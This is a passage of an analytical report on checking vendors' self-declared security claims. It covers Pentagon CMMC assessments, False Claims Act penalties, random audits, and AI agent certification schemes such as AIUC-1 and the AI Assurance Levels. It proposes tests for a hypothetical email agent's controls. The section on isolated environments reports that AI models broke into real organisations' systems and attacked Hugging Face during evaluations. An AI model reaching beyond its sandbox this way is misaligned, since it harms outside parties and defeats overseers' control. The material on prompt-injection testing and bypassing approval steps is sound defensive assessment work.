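Self-assessments under the programme began in November 2025, and third-party assessments at Level 2 were due to follow on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the third-party assessments and ordered a 60-day review. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and from those open for bids, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Self-assessments remain in place. By late October, the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). However, the pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

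The department justified the suspension by citing cost estimates from the Small Business Administration: $593,800 per certification for a small company that needs an outside assessment, and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that suppliers had said these costs and the long waits for assessors were making them reconsider defence work. One witness at the November hearing, whose company has five employees, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

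Assessors were also scarce. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) cites the Small Business Administration's figure of about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small companies. If all those companies needed an assessment every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 400 a year. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage.

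These are serious objections to assessing everyone, but they are weaker as a defence of self-assessment. The agency estimates that a small company that assesses itself still spends about two-thirds as much as one that hires an assessor. Much of the burden therefore seems to come from meeting and documenting the 110 requirements, which contractors have been obliged to meet since the end of 2017. A company that accurately reported a perfect score would pay mostly to prove that it meets them. If certification would cost a company with a perfect score far more than that, the extra money would probably go on controls it had already claimed to have.

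Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, made a different objection in September: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She said an assessment is a check at one point in time. That's correct, but it applies at least as strongly to a self-assessment, which nobody independent has checked.

In January 2025, the US Department of Defense's Inspector General reported that officials had not effectively implemented the process for authorising outside organisations to carry out CMMC assessments. The department therefore lacked assurance that every authorised assessor met its requirements.

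Another review published that month suggests that an outside auditor's approval isn't enough to make a contractor's score reliable, although the review concerned contractors' costs and not their security. The DoD Inspector General (2025) examined 16 cost audits by private auditors and found departures from auditing standards in 11. In eight, the auditors had not obtained enough evidence to support their conclusions. The reviewers had picked audits that covered high costs but questioned few of them, so the rate for all such audits may be lower.

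### Isolated environments and declared tools

Claims about AI systems have been wrong in ways a defence assessor would recognise. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on another incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The evaluation environments were supposed to be isolated, but agents inside them could reach the internet.

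The developers relied on that isolation themselves, so they had little reason to misdescribe it and were probably just mistaken. Heavier penalties for lying do little about sincere mistakes, but someone who tries to reach the internet from inside the environment may find them. If developers with large security teams can be wrong about isolation, a small vendor with an architecture diagram, like the email vendor, can be wrong about its sandbox too. As with the defence settlements, a few incidents don't establish how often such claims fail.

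In *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (2024), Jaff, Wu and colleagues studied one type of agent tool, the outside services that customised versions of ChatGPT can call. They used a language model to list the kinds of data each service collects, based on its technical specification, and then looked for those kinds in the service's privacy policy. Only 5.8% of the services clearly disclosed their data collection.

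The study compares two things that a developer wrote, so it doesn't measure what the services did while running. A specification may itself leave out some of the data. An incomplete privacy policy is also different from a false security claim, and the market for such tools has changed a great deal since 2024. The result still supports a modest rule for assessors, that a tool's description is a self-declaration like any other. For example, the email vendor might say that its calendar tool creates an entry, when the tool also emails an invitation to every guest.

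### When a penalty is large enough to deter

Suppose a company knows that a claim is false and is deciding, purely on the money, whether to make it. It gains *G* from the false claim, perhaps by winning a contract or by saving the cost of a control. With probability *p*, someone detects the falsehood and the company pays a total of *F*. The claim is a bad bet if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

If the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to deter a false claim. A small vendor that saves $40,000 by not building a proper approval step would need to face a penalty of more than $2 million, which might be more than the company is worth. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond some point raising the penalty adds no deterrence.

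The usual legal threat to US contractors is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for payment. Actual settlements are far below 50 times the gain. LOGZONE paid $507,144, twice the $253,572 that counted as restitution, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The companies in A&O Shearman's *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million* also paid twice their restitution, which was $4.2 million. If restitution roughly equals the gain, a penalty of this size deters only when the chance of being caught is above 50%.

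The true threshold is probably lower, for two reasons. Restitution may be larger than the company's gain. If the gain was a fifth of the restitution, the settlement is ten times the gain, and a 10% chance of detection is enough. The company also pays lawyers and may lose customers.

A company also risks detection every year it keeps a false score in the database. A 2% annual chance of detection grows to about 8% over four years, roughly how long the government says LOGZONE was out of compliance. If detection at any point costs the company the gains of all four years, the penalty needs to be about 13 times the total gain instead of 50 times.

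Negotiated settlements weaken the deterrent, because a company that expects to settle will judge the risk by the likely settlement rather than the statutory maximum. In the Georgia Tech case, the government sought as much as $28 million in damages and penalties on contracts worth about $31 million, and settled for about 3% of the $28 million.

The government reduces the penalty for companies that come forward. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* reports that Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million and received credit for cooperation after voluntarily disclosing violations. This gives companies a reason to correct errors they discover. MORSECORP took 11 months to correct its score, and Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes its settlement as the first based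 on a failure to update a score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. But the reduction has to shrink once an inspection is announced, because otherwise a company can exaggerate for years and confess only when it is about to be caught.

Most customers of an AI agent could not use this law, because it covers only claims for government money. A private customer that discovers a false answer in a questionnaire can sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the contract made the answer binding and the customer can prove its loss. It can also drop the vendor, and losing a large customer may well deter a vendor more than a lawsuit would.

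### Signatures and whistleblowers

A signed affirmation can make a false claim easier to punish, because a director who signed a specific statement will find it harder to argue later that nobody at the company had made the claim. It may also lead the director to ask the engineers for evidence before signing. It doesn't make a false claim more likely to be detected. The statement has to be specific for this to work. Signing "We take appropriate measures to supervise the agent" carries almost no risk, whereas "no message, including a calendar invitation, leaves the company without a person's approval" can turn out to be false.

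Signatures can also discourage testing. If liability depends on what the company knew, a director may prefer not to commission a test because a bad result would be on file. The False Claims Act partly removes this incentive because it counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, but an ordinary commercial contract may not.

Whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detection. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the total. Insiders like these may know, for example, that the company deleted a bad test report.

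But the reward depends on the size of the recovery. If a private customer recovered $50,000 from the email vendor and paid an engineer the same 18%, the engineer would get $9,000 and might lose their job. A vendor with six employees could also easily guess who had spoken. Rewards therefore suit large contracts and large companies better than the small vendors that sell many AI agents. They also don't help when nobody inside the company has noticed the problem. LOGZONE's case came from a government assessment and involved no whistleblower, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*.

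### Random checks

Random checks can catch honest mistakes as well as lies, and they cost much less than assessing everyone. If the Pentagon's 100 or so assessors examined a random 5% of 120,000 small contractors each year, each would have about 60 assessments to do instead of 400, which is still a heavy load but closer to manageable. A contractor with a badly inflated score would face at least a 5% chance of detection each year, assuming assessors rarely miss a large gap, so the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain to deter inflated scores. Penalties of twice the restitution would still be too low in many cases. Random checks and larger penalties therefore work best together.

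An assessor of a single agent can apply the same idea to claims instead of companies. Suppose the assessor has time to test only one of the email vendor's five claims properly, and picks it at random after the vendor has submitted all its evidence. If one claim is false, the chance of catching it is 20%. If the vendor saved $30,000 by making the false claim and would lose a contract worth $200,000 in profit if caught, its expected loss is $40,000, more than it saved. This deters the vendor only if it can't predict which claim will be tested and believes the customer would leave. An assessor who always tests the tool list because it's easiest gives the vendor no reason to be careful about the other four claims.

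At least 150 scores fell after news of the government's assessments, and companies seem to have revised their claims before anyone visited them. This is consistent with the reasoning above, but there was no comparison group, and companies may have learned more about the requirements during the same months.

Much better evidence comes from a randomised experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain plants in Gujarat had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The experiment covered 473 plants and moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a different arrangement for two years:

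- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants that still chose their own auditors.

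The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect their honesty, because the plants that got the new arrangement were chosen at random. It is less informative about which change produced the effect, since those plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together. An assessment scheme that copied only the back-checks might not get the same result.

The Gujarat experiment also does not directly concern self-declarations. The auditors were outsiders who misreported because the companies they measured had hired them. The result therefore applies most directly to certification of AI agents where the vendor pays the certifier. It is probably also relevant to vendors' own reports, because a vendor's staff depend on the vendor even more than a hired auditor does, but the experiment did not test that.

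Two differences make the method harder to use on AI agents. The regulator in Gujarat could require every plant to accept a visit, but a private customer can require this of a vendor only if the contract allows it. The second difference is that a technician can measure a chimney again with the same kind of instrument and compare the result with a published limit, whereas testing the claims about the email agent first requires agreed definitions of terms such as "message". A back-check also has to run on the same version of the agent with the same settings. Otherwise, a vendor whose agent fails the second test can say that the agent has changed since the first, and the assessor may be unable to tell whether that is true.

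## What do current AI assessment schemes accept on the vendor's word?

AI assessment schemes differ in how much outside checking they require before a vendor can advertise the result. In some, nobody checks the vendor's answers. In others, an auditor reads the vendor's records or a tester attacks its agent, but part of the conclusion still relies on the vendor's own statements.

### What agent developers publish

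Before asking a vendor for private evidence, an assessor can read what the vendor has already published. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept the general-purpose, publicly available agents that either drew attention from many users or came from a major developer. For each agent, they looked for 45 pieces of information in documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

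They did not test how the agents behaved, so the index measures disclosure and not security. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, and a published result may be wrong. The main counts were:

- Four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer reports its safety tests and the risks it found. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
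- For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23 agents, there was no information about third-party testing. The index documents such testing for only three.

According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only the four with their own system cards disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. One of the paper's case studies counts only two agents with their own card, so deciding what is agent-specific may involve some judgement. The distinction still matters because a card for the underlying model leaves out the tools and permissions that the agent adds.

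Developers of workplace agents, such as the hypothetical email agent, published the least safety information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 66% of the safety entries for these agents, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Workplace vendors tend to publish compliance certificates instead. HubSpot, for example, lists several for its Breeze agents and states that an outside firm carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, but it does not publish the test's method or results.

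No later edition of the index seems to have appeared, and some of these developers have probably published more since. The selection also favoured large or well-known companies. Small vendors may disclose even less, although the index can't show that.

### What the assessor does under each scheme

The table compares the main schemes by how much of the result comes from the assessor's own work.

| Scheme | What an outside assessor does | What rests on the vendor's word |
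|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Nothing | Every questionnaire answer |
| STAR for AI, above Level 1 | Audits the vendor | Anything outside the audit's scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Audits how the company manages AI | How a particular agent behaves |
| AIUC-1 | Audits the controls and attacks the agent | Controls for which documents are enough |
| EU AI Act, internal control | Nothing | The whole declaration of conformity |
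| EU AI Act, notified body | Examines documents and can run tests | Test results that the body accepts without repeating |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs STAR for AI. At Level 1, a vendor completes a questionnaire and the association publishes it. Publication gives former employees, competitors and other customers a chance to notice false answers. Lying is therefore probably a little riskier for the vendor than in a private questionnaire, which only one customer sees. Publication helps little if the answers are too vague to disprove.

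ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in a company. It covers who is responsible, how the company assesses risks and how it corrects problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited certification body. The auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

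An auditor working to this standard could verify that the email vendor reviews every new tool before release by comparing a list of released tools with the review records, rather than taking the vendor's word for it. But the auditor would not have to test whether the approval step stops a calendar invitation to an outside address. A company can follow its review procedure and still approve a badly designed control.

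A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certification bodies. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and aims to make those bodies competent and consistent. This makes a careless audit less likely, but the audit still examines management and doesn't test the agent.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system. Under Article 43, providers use internal control for most of the high-risk uses listed in the law, such as recruitment and credit scoring. This means they check their own quality system and technical documentation and sign a declaration. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose between internal control and a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national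 authority) if they have fully applied the official standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing assessment rules for those products.

A notified body relies less on the provider's word, though most providers of systems on the high-risk list will never be assessed by one. The body examines the technical documentation, can ask for more evidence, and must run tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

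EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A sales email agent is probably not high-risk, so its vendor would need neither assessment route. A version for screening job applicants would be high-risk, but the vendor would still assess itself.

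### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains that it has more than 50 controls and covers risks that a SOC 2 examination does not, such as prompt injection.

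Certification has roughly these steps:

1. The vendor decides which agent to certify. If it has several, it typically starts with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff review the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and help it close the gaps they find.
3. An auditor that the vendor picks from the firms AIUC has accredited collects evidence and writes a report.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios.
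5. AIUC issues a certificate. The audit is annual, and technical retests follow every quarter.

The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the certification body BSI, describes the audit as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, which would give direct evidence of how the agent is set up. But both firms sell the audit, and Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and on harm to society.

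Accounts also differ on who runs the attack tests. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says the accredited auditor is responsible for them. Zeltser says AIUC does the technical testing, and he is probably right. When Schellman, the first accredited auditor, announced its role, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani described Schellman's audit work as sitting alongside "our technical evaluations".

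AIUC-1 differs from a questionnaire mainly in its tests, but the number of tests can overstate the evidence they provide. Mindgard notes that the more than 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attacks. If an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.06%. If the set instead consists of 100 attacks in 50 versions each, and all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent trials and the bound is about 3%. The real bound depends on how similar the versions are, so a customer should ask how many distinct attacks the testers used against the agent's own tools.

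AIUC's *Response to Consultation* shows how the scheme separates evidence about settings from evidence about behaviour. It was submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and uses the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The "implementation evidence" is the vendor's settings for permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls. The "independent test evidence" comes from an assessment that tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data.

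For the email vendor, this would provide better evidence for the claim about six tools, because a tester would try to make the agent go beyond them. It might provide none for the approval claim, because in AIUC's example, human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, which the assessment includes only if somebody selects it. A customer could therefore receive a valid certificate for an agent whose approval step nobody examined. The logging claim would get partial support, because the records of tool calls can be genuine but incomplete.

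### Scope and quarterly retests

The vendor's control over scope probably still leaves the most room for self-declaration. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The vendor therefore chooses which product to submit, and which of its tools, data flows and uses the certificate covers. The email vendor could certify a version that drafts replies and sell another that sends them. Even if the auditor and tester did nothing wrong, customers would learn little from the certificate about the product they bought. Zeltser advises customers to check that the scope names the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows, and to distrust one that says only "the agent".

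The quarterly retests give the assessor more recent evidence than an annual audit alone. But Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a customer has to ask separately for the latest retest. Mindgard says a vendor must complete the retests to keep its certificate, which lasts 12 months. It also says AIUC hasn't published what happens after a failed retest or how long the vendor gets to fix the problem. Retests would be far less useful to customers if vendors had six months to fix a failure than if a failure suspended the certificate within days. Customers can require the vendor, in the contract, to report any failed retest promptly.

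### AIUC's conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC benefits when more agents are certified, and a strict test could reduce their number. It also helps vendors fix weaknesses before the tests, so a bad result may reflect poorly on its own advice.

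Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. Letting the vendor choose its auditor adds to the problem, because audit firms compete for repeat business. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive to please the companies that hired them. Under AIUC-1, at least, someone other than the vendor's chosen auditor runs the technical tests.

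AIUC's founders reply that insurance disciplines them, because certifying unsafe agents would lead to insured losses that hurt AIUC. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and gives insurers a reason to track what goes wrong. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not normally insure the bonds they rated.

The strength of the discipline depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies and earns commission, some of which may depend on low losses, while a partner insurer pays the claims. If so, AIUC loses money on a claim mostly through reduced commission. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC keeps $20,000, of which $5,000 depends on low losses. A $1 million claim would cost the insurer $1 million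 and AIUC $5,000 on that policy. A large claim might also eliminate the loss-dependent commission on other policies, and a series of them could lead the insurer to end the partnership, which would cost AIUC much more.

The insurer therefore has the stronger incentive to make the tests strict, and customers would benefit from knowing whether it reviews them. Insurance also creates no incentive for careful decisions about certified agents that nobody insures, or about harms the policy excludes. The founders' reply is a good reason to trust AIUC more than an ordinary certifier that bears no losses, but it doesn't replace an outside check on AIUC's own testing. Under ISO/IEC 42001, separate accreditation bodies provide such a check by overseeing the certifiers.

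### The AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers

For the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole organisation. They define four AI Assurance Levels partly by what the auditor still has to assume:

- **Level 1, limited assurance.** Auditors run their own tests on several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off if necessary. They take most of the company's statements about itself at face value, so they can't detect undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment or a gap between the documents and actual practice.
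- **Level 2, moderate assurance.** Auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.
- **Level 3, high assurance.** Several auditors work with the company for years, with full access to its models and the authority to examine any decision. They assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.
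- **Level 4, very high assurance.** Auditors verify continuously, using hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

Auditors have to rely on something at every level, but at higher levels they rely more on their own instruments and less on the company's statements, and their conclusions change as a result. At Level 1, they might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a negative conclusion, like an accountant's limited assurance. At Level 2, they might confirm that they reproduced the company's test results and that the company followed its own release rules.

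Brundage and colleagues call Level 1 the peak of current practice because a few recent assessments have reached it, while most outsiders still have much less access. In January 2026 they expected Level 2 to become feasible by mid-year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They acknowledge that some other industries would not accept Level 1 work as an audit.

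Levels 3 and 4 face technical and organisational obstacles. To rule out a large hidden training run, for example, auditors would need to account for how the company used its computing power, which is difficult. At lower levels, they will probably have to take the company's word on such matters. Auditors also need ways to examine models without being able to leak them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models not in production. Level 3's organisational requirements include several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit, and payment from someone other than the audited company. The paper suggests early 2027 as a possible date for Level 3 and late 2027 for Level 4, but both dates are uncertain and depend on large investments starting soon.

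Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that Level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 $1 million or more, and the top levels several million dollars a year. These prices may be manageable for a frontier developer but not for a small email vendor. The estimates and the proposal come partly from people who stand to gain from more auditing, including AIUC's co-founder Dattani and staff of several assessment organisations.

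### Who decides how much outsiders see

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, is more cautious about outside assessment. In its 2025 report, the Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. Assessors can confirm a developer's work, apply their own methods to the same safety claims, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Assessors who help design or run the developer's tests in this last role are not really checking its claims.

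Brundage and colleagues differ from the Forum's report over who controls outside assessment, not over the need for internal testing. Developers know their systems best, and an outsider who arrives a few weeks before a release can't replace years of internal work. In the Forum's report, developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they expect to be useful. The report also suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for models far from dangerous capability levels. But the evidence that a model is far from those levels comes largely from the developer's own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer may also order too little outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to widen the scope when they find a problem.

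The Forum's description of replication supports giving auditors this freedom. The Forum says that assessors who rerun a developer's tests often find that the developer made mistakes in running them or that small changes in wording alter the results.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch a release decision as it happens instead of reading the company's account afterwards. How much they add will depend on the terms, especially whether the company can limit what they see, edit what they publish or end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

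A developer can drop a voluntary pledge, but not a legal duty such as the Illinois audit requirement due to apply from 2028. However, a duty to hire an auditor doesn't by itself settle who picks the auditor. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals in which the state licenses private verification bodies that compete to certify developers. It argues that a developer who can choose among them has the same conflict of interest as any company that hires its own examiner. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own capital at stake.

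## How can an assessor check a claimed control?

An assessor can check a control by reading about it, asking people about it or trying it out. US government assessors call these methods examine, interview and test, the terms used in SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing security controls (2022). Vendors can easily prepare for the first two methods. Testing is harder to prepare for, but a badly designed test can also give a false result.

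### Examine, interview and test

Ross and Pillitteri (2024) apply the three methods to contractors' systems in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*. Examining means reviewing or analysing something such as a policy, a setting or a log. Interviewing means discussing the control with the people responsible for it. Testing means operating the control under specified conditions and comparing the result with what should happen.

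For a rule that only certain staff may have administrator accounts, Ross and Pillitteri suggest reading the list of those accounts and the system's settings, interviewing the system administrators, and testing the mechanism that enforces the rule. Their guide leaves the choice of methods to the people involved and sets no minimum number. One assessor can follow it by only reading documents and another by attacking the system, so a customer should ask which methods the assessor used for each claim.

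Their guide allows two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second covers both controls that failed and controls the assessor couldn't learn enough about. A customer needs to know which case applies, because a vendor can fix missing evidence by giving the assessor more access, while a failed control needs repair. Srivastava distinguishes the two cases with the statuses "refuted" and "unresolved".

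Each method can vary in depth and coverage. Depth is the rigour and detail of the work, and NIST defines coverage as its breadth, including how many items of each type the assessor looks at. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive, and NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* explains what these levels mean in practice. At basic depth, the assessor reviews a document for obvious errors and omissions. Focused depth requires closer study, and comprehensive depth requires analysis thorough enough to judge whether the document is correct and complete. Basic coverage means a representative sample, focused coverage adds especially important items, and comprehensive coverage adds still more items.

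An assessor who reads every line of the email agent's approval code has checked it in depth, but may have looked at only one installation and could miss a customer whose administrator turned approval off. Checking that approval is switched on for all 200 customers has wide coverage but little depth, so it could miss a fault in the code that affects everybody.

The control itself can also have gaps in coverage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information* (2026) gives the example of a fence around three-quarters of a site. The answer to "is there a fence?" is yes, but an intruder can walk in through the gap. An approval step that checks emails but not calendar invitations has the same fault.

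### Checking the email agent's five claims

The table applies the methods to the hypothetical vendor's claims. Before starting, the assessor should write down what result would refute each claim. Otherwise, the assessor can easily dismiss a contrary result as an exception.

| Claim | Read | Ask | Run | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only six tools | Tool settings and the permissions granted to the agent | The developer who adds tools: is there a test mode with more? | A direct call to a seventh tool | The call executes |
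| Sandbox without internet access | Network rules for the sandbox | Who can change the rules, and do software updates bypass them? | A script that tries several routes to a server the assessor controls | Any traffic from the script arrives |
| Human approval of outside messages | The approval rules and the definition of "message" | Salespeople: how do they decide, and how long do they take? | Emails, forwards and calendar invitations to an outside mailbox | Anything arrives without approval |
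| Every tool call logged | The logger's design and its error handling | Engineers: which calls do not pass through the logger? | A known number of marked calls, including some that fail or time out | A call has no log entry |
| Fewer than 1% of injected instructions followed | The report on every run of the test suite | Who wrote the attacks, and had the developers seen them? | A new test with its size and threshold fixed in advance | A failure rate clearly above 1% |

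The interviews mostly help the assessor find better tests. If an engineer mentions that software updates reach the sandbox through a special route, the assessor learns where to attack. The engineer's assurance that nothing else can use that route is much less useful.

The approval claim needs two tests, because the software has to hold each message and a person has to reject the harmful ones. The assessor can test the software by leaving messages unapproved and checking that they aren't sent. To test the salespeople, the assessor has to mix harmful messages into their usual queue without warning them, while they work at their normal pace. Srivastava credits human oversight only on this kind of evidence, and counts the claim as refuted if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. The test also needs enough harmful messages. If the salespeople reject ten out of ten, the 95% confidence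 interval for their true detection rate still runs from 69% to 100%.

The assessor should also find out what happens when part of the system breaks. If the approval service goes offline and the agent sends its messages anyway, an attacker who can overload the service can bypass approval. Srivastava's list of conditions for testing important controls includes partial outages, heavy load and failure of the monitoring.

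### A second source for the tool list

The vendor's tool list is a statement about what the agent can do. Other systems hold records from which the assessor can check it:

- The identity provider, which manages accounts and permissions, has a record of what the agent's account may access.
- The secret store holds the passwords and keys the agent needs to log in to other services.
- The gateway, the software through which tool calls pass, has its own list of permitted calls.

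Suppose the vendor declares six tools, but the secret store also holds a key for a file-sharing service that none of them uses. The key gives the assessor a reason to ask about the service and try a call to it, but it doesn't refute the claim, because it may belong to a tool the vendor removed last year. The permissions can also be wider than the tools need. If the agent's account can delete mail but none of the six tools deletes anything, an attacker who obtained the account's credentials could do more than the tool list suggests.

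The comparison is weaker if all the records come from one place. Many companies generate their settings from a single file, and an error in that file would appear in every system, so three matching lists would amount to one piece of evidence. A system the vendor doesn't run is a better second source. For example, the customer's identity provider often records the permissions the agent received when the customer connected it to the mail system, and the customer can read that record without asking the vendor.

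### What each level of access permits

How much an assessor can check depends on access. NIST's *black box testing* defines testing that assumes no knowledge of a system's internal structure, and NIST's *comprehensive testing* defines white box testing, which assumes substantial knowledge of it. A finer division of access is useful for AI agents because the vendor's software and the model inside it often belong to different companies.

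| Access | What the assessor can do | What remains hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outside use of the product | Send attacks and observe what the agent does | Why an attack failed, and whether other customers have the same settings |
| Configuration and logs | Check tools, permissions and approval rules, and find gaps in the log | Whether the code enforces the settings in every case |
| Source code | Look for routes around the approval step or the logger | Whether the running product was built from that code |
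| Model internals | Study how the model processes an attack, and look for hidden behaviour | How people and surrounding software will behave |

An assessor with only outside access can refute several of the email vendor's claims but can confirm almost none. One calendar invitation that goes out without approval refutes the approval claim. Even if a hundred are blocked, an administrator's setting may still let invitations through.

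Access to the configuration probably offers the most benefit for the least effort. Four of the five claims concern software outside the model, so an assessor with the settings and a test account could design much more targeted tests. Model internals matter mainly for the claim about injected instructions, and a vendor that rents its model from another developer usually can't grant access to them.

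Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. They suggest ways to limit the risk of leaks, such as showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly. A summary would protect secrets, but the auditor would also have to trust the AI system that wrote it.

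An assessor with deep access can still be given altered evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) separates how much an assessor sees from whether anybody could have altered it. For example, an assessor who reads all the source code may be reading a cleaned-up copy. To rule this out, the assessor could build the product from the code and compare the result with what customers run.

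### Forcing the failure

Controls outside the model act only when something has already gone wrong, so testing them by attacking the agent is slow. If the model follows 1% of injected instructions, 300 injected emails will produce only about three harmful messages for an approval step to stop. The report might describe a test with 300 attacks, but the assessor would have only about three trials of the approval step.

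An assessor can test a control more quickly by skipping the model and making the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker had fully succeeded, to see whether the control stops it. Three hundred of these forced calls give 300 trials of the approval step. In Srivastava's invented refund example, 3 of 20 injected notes led the agent to attempt a refund over the limit. The test of the server-side check used forced calls because its purpose was to find out whether such a refund could go through.

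The assessor also has to look for the result in the right place. For the email agent, the best place is the outside mailbox, because the agent may write a polite reply while sending the price list to a competitor. Srivastava therefore evaluates the whole sequence of actions, including tool calls and approvals, and does not treat a correct final answer as proof that the agent stayed within its authority.

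### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials produce no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, so

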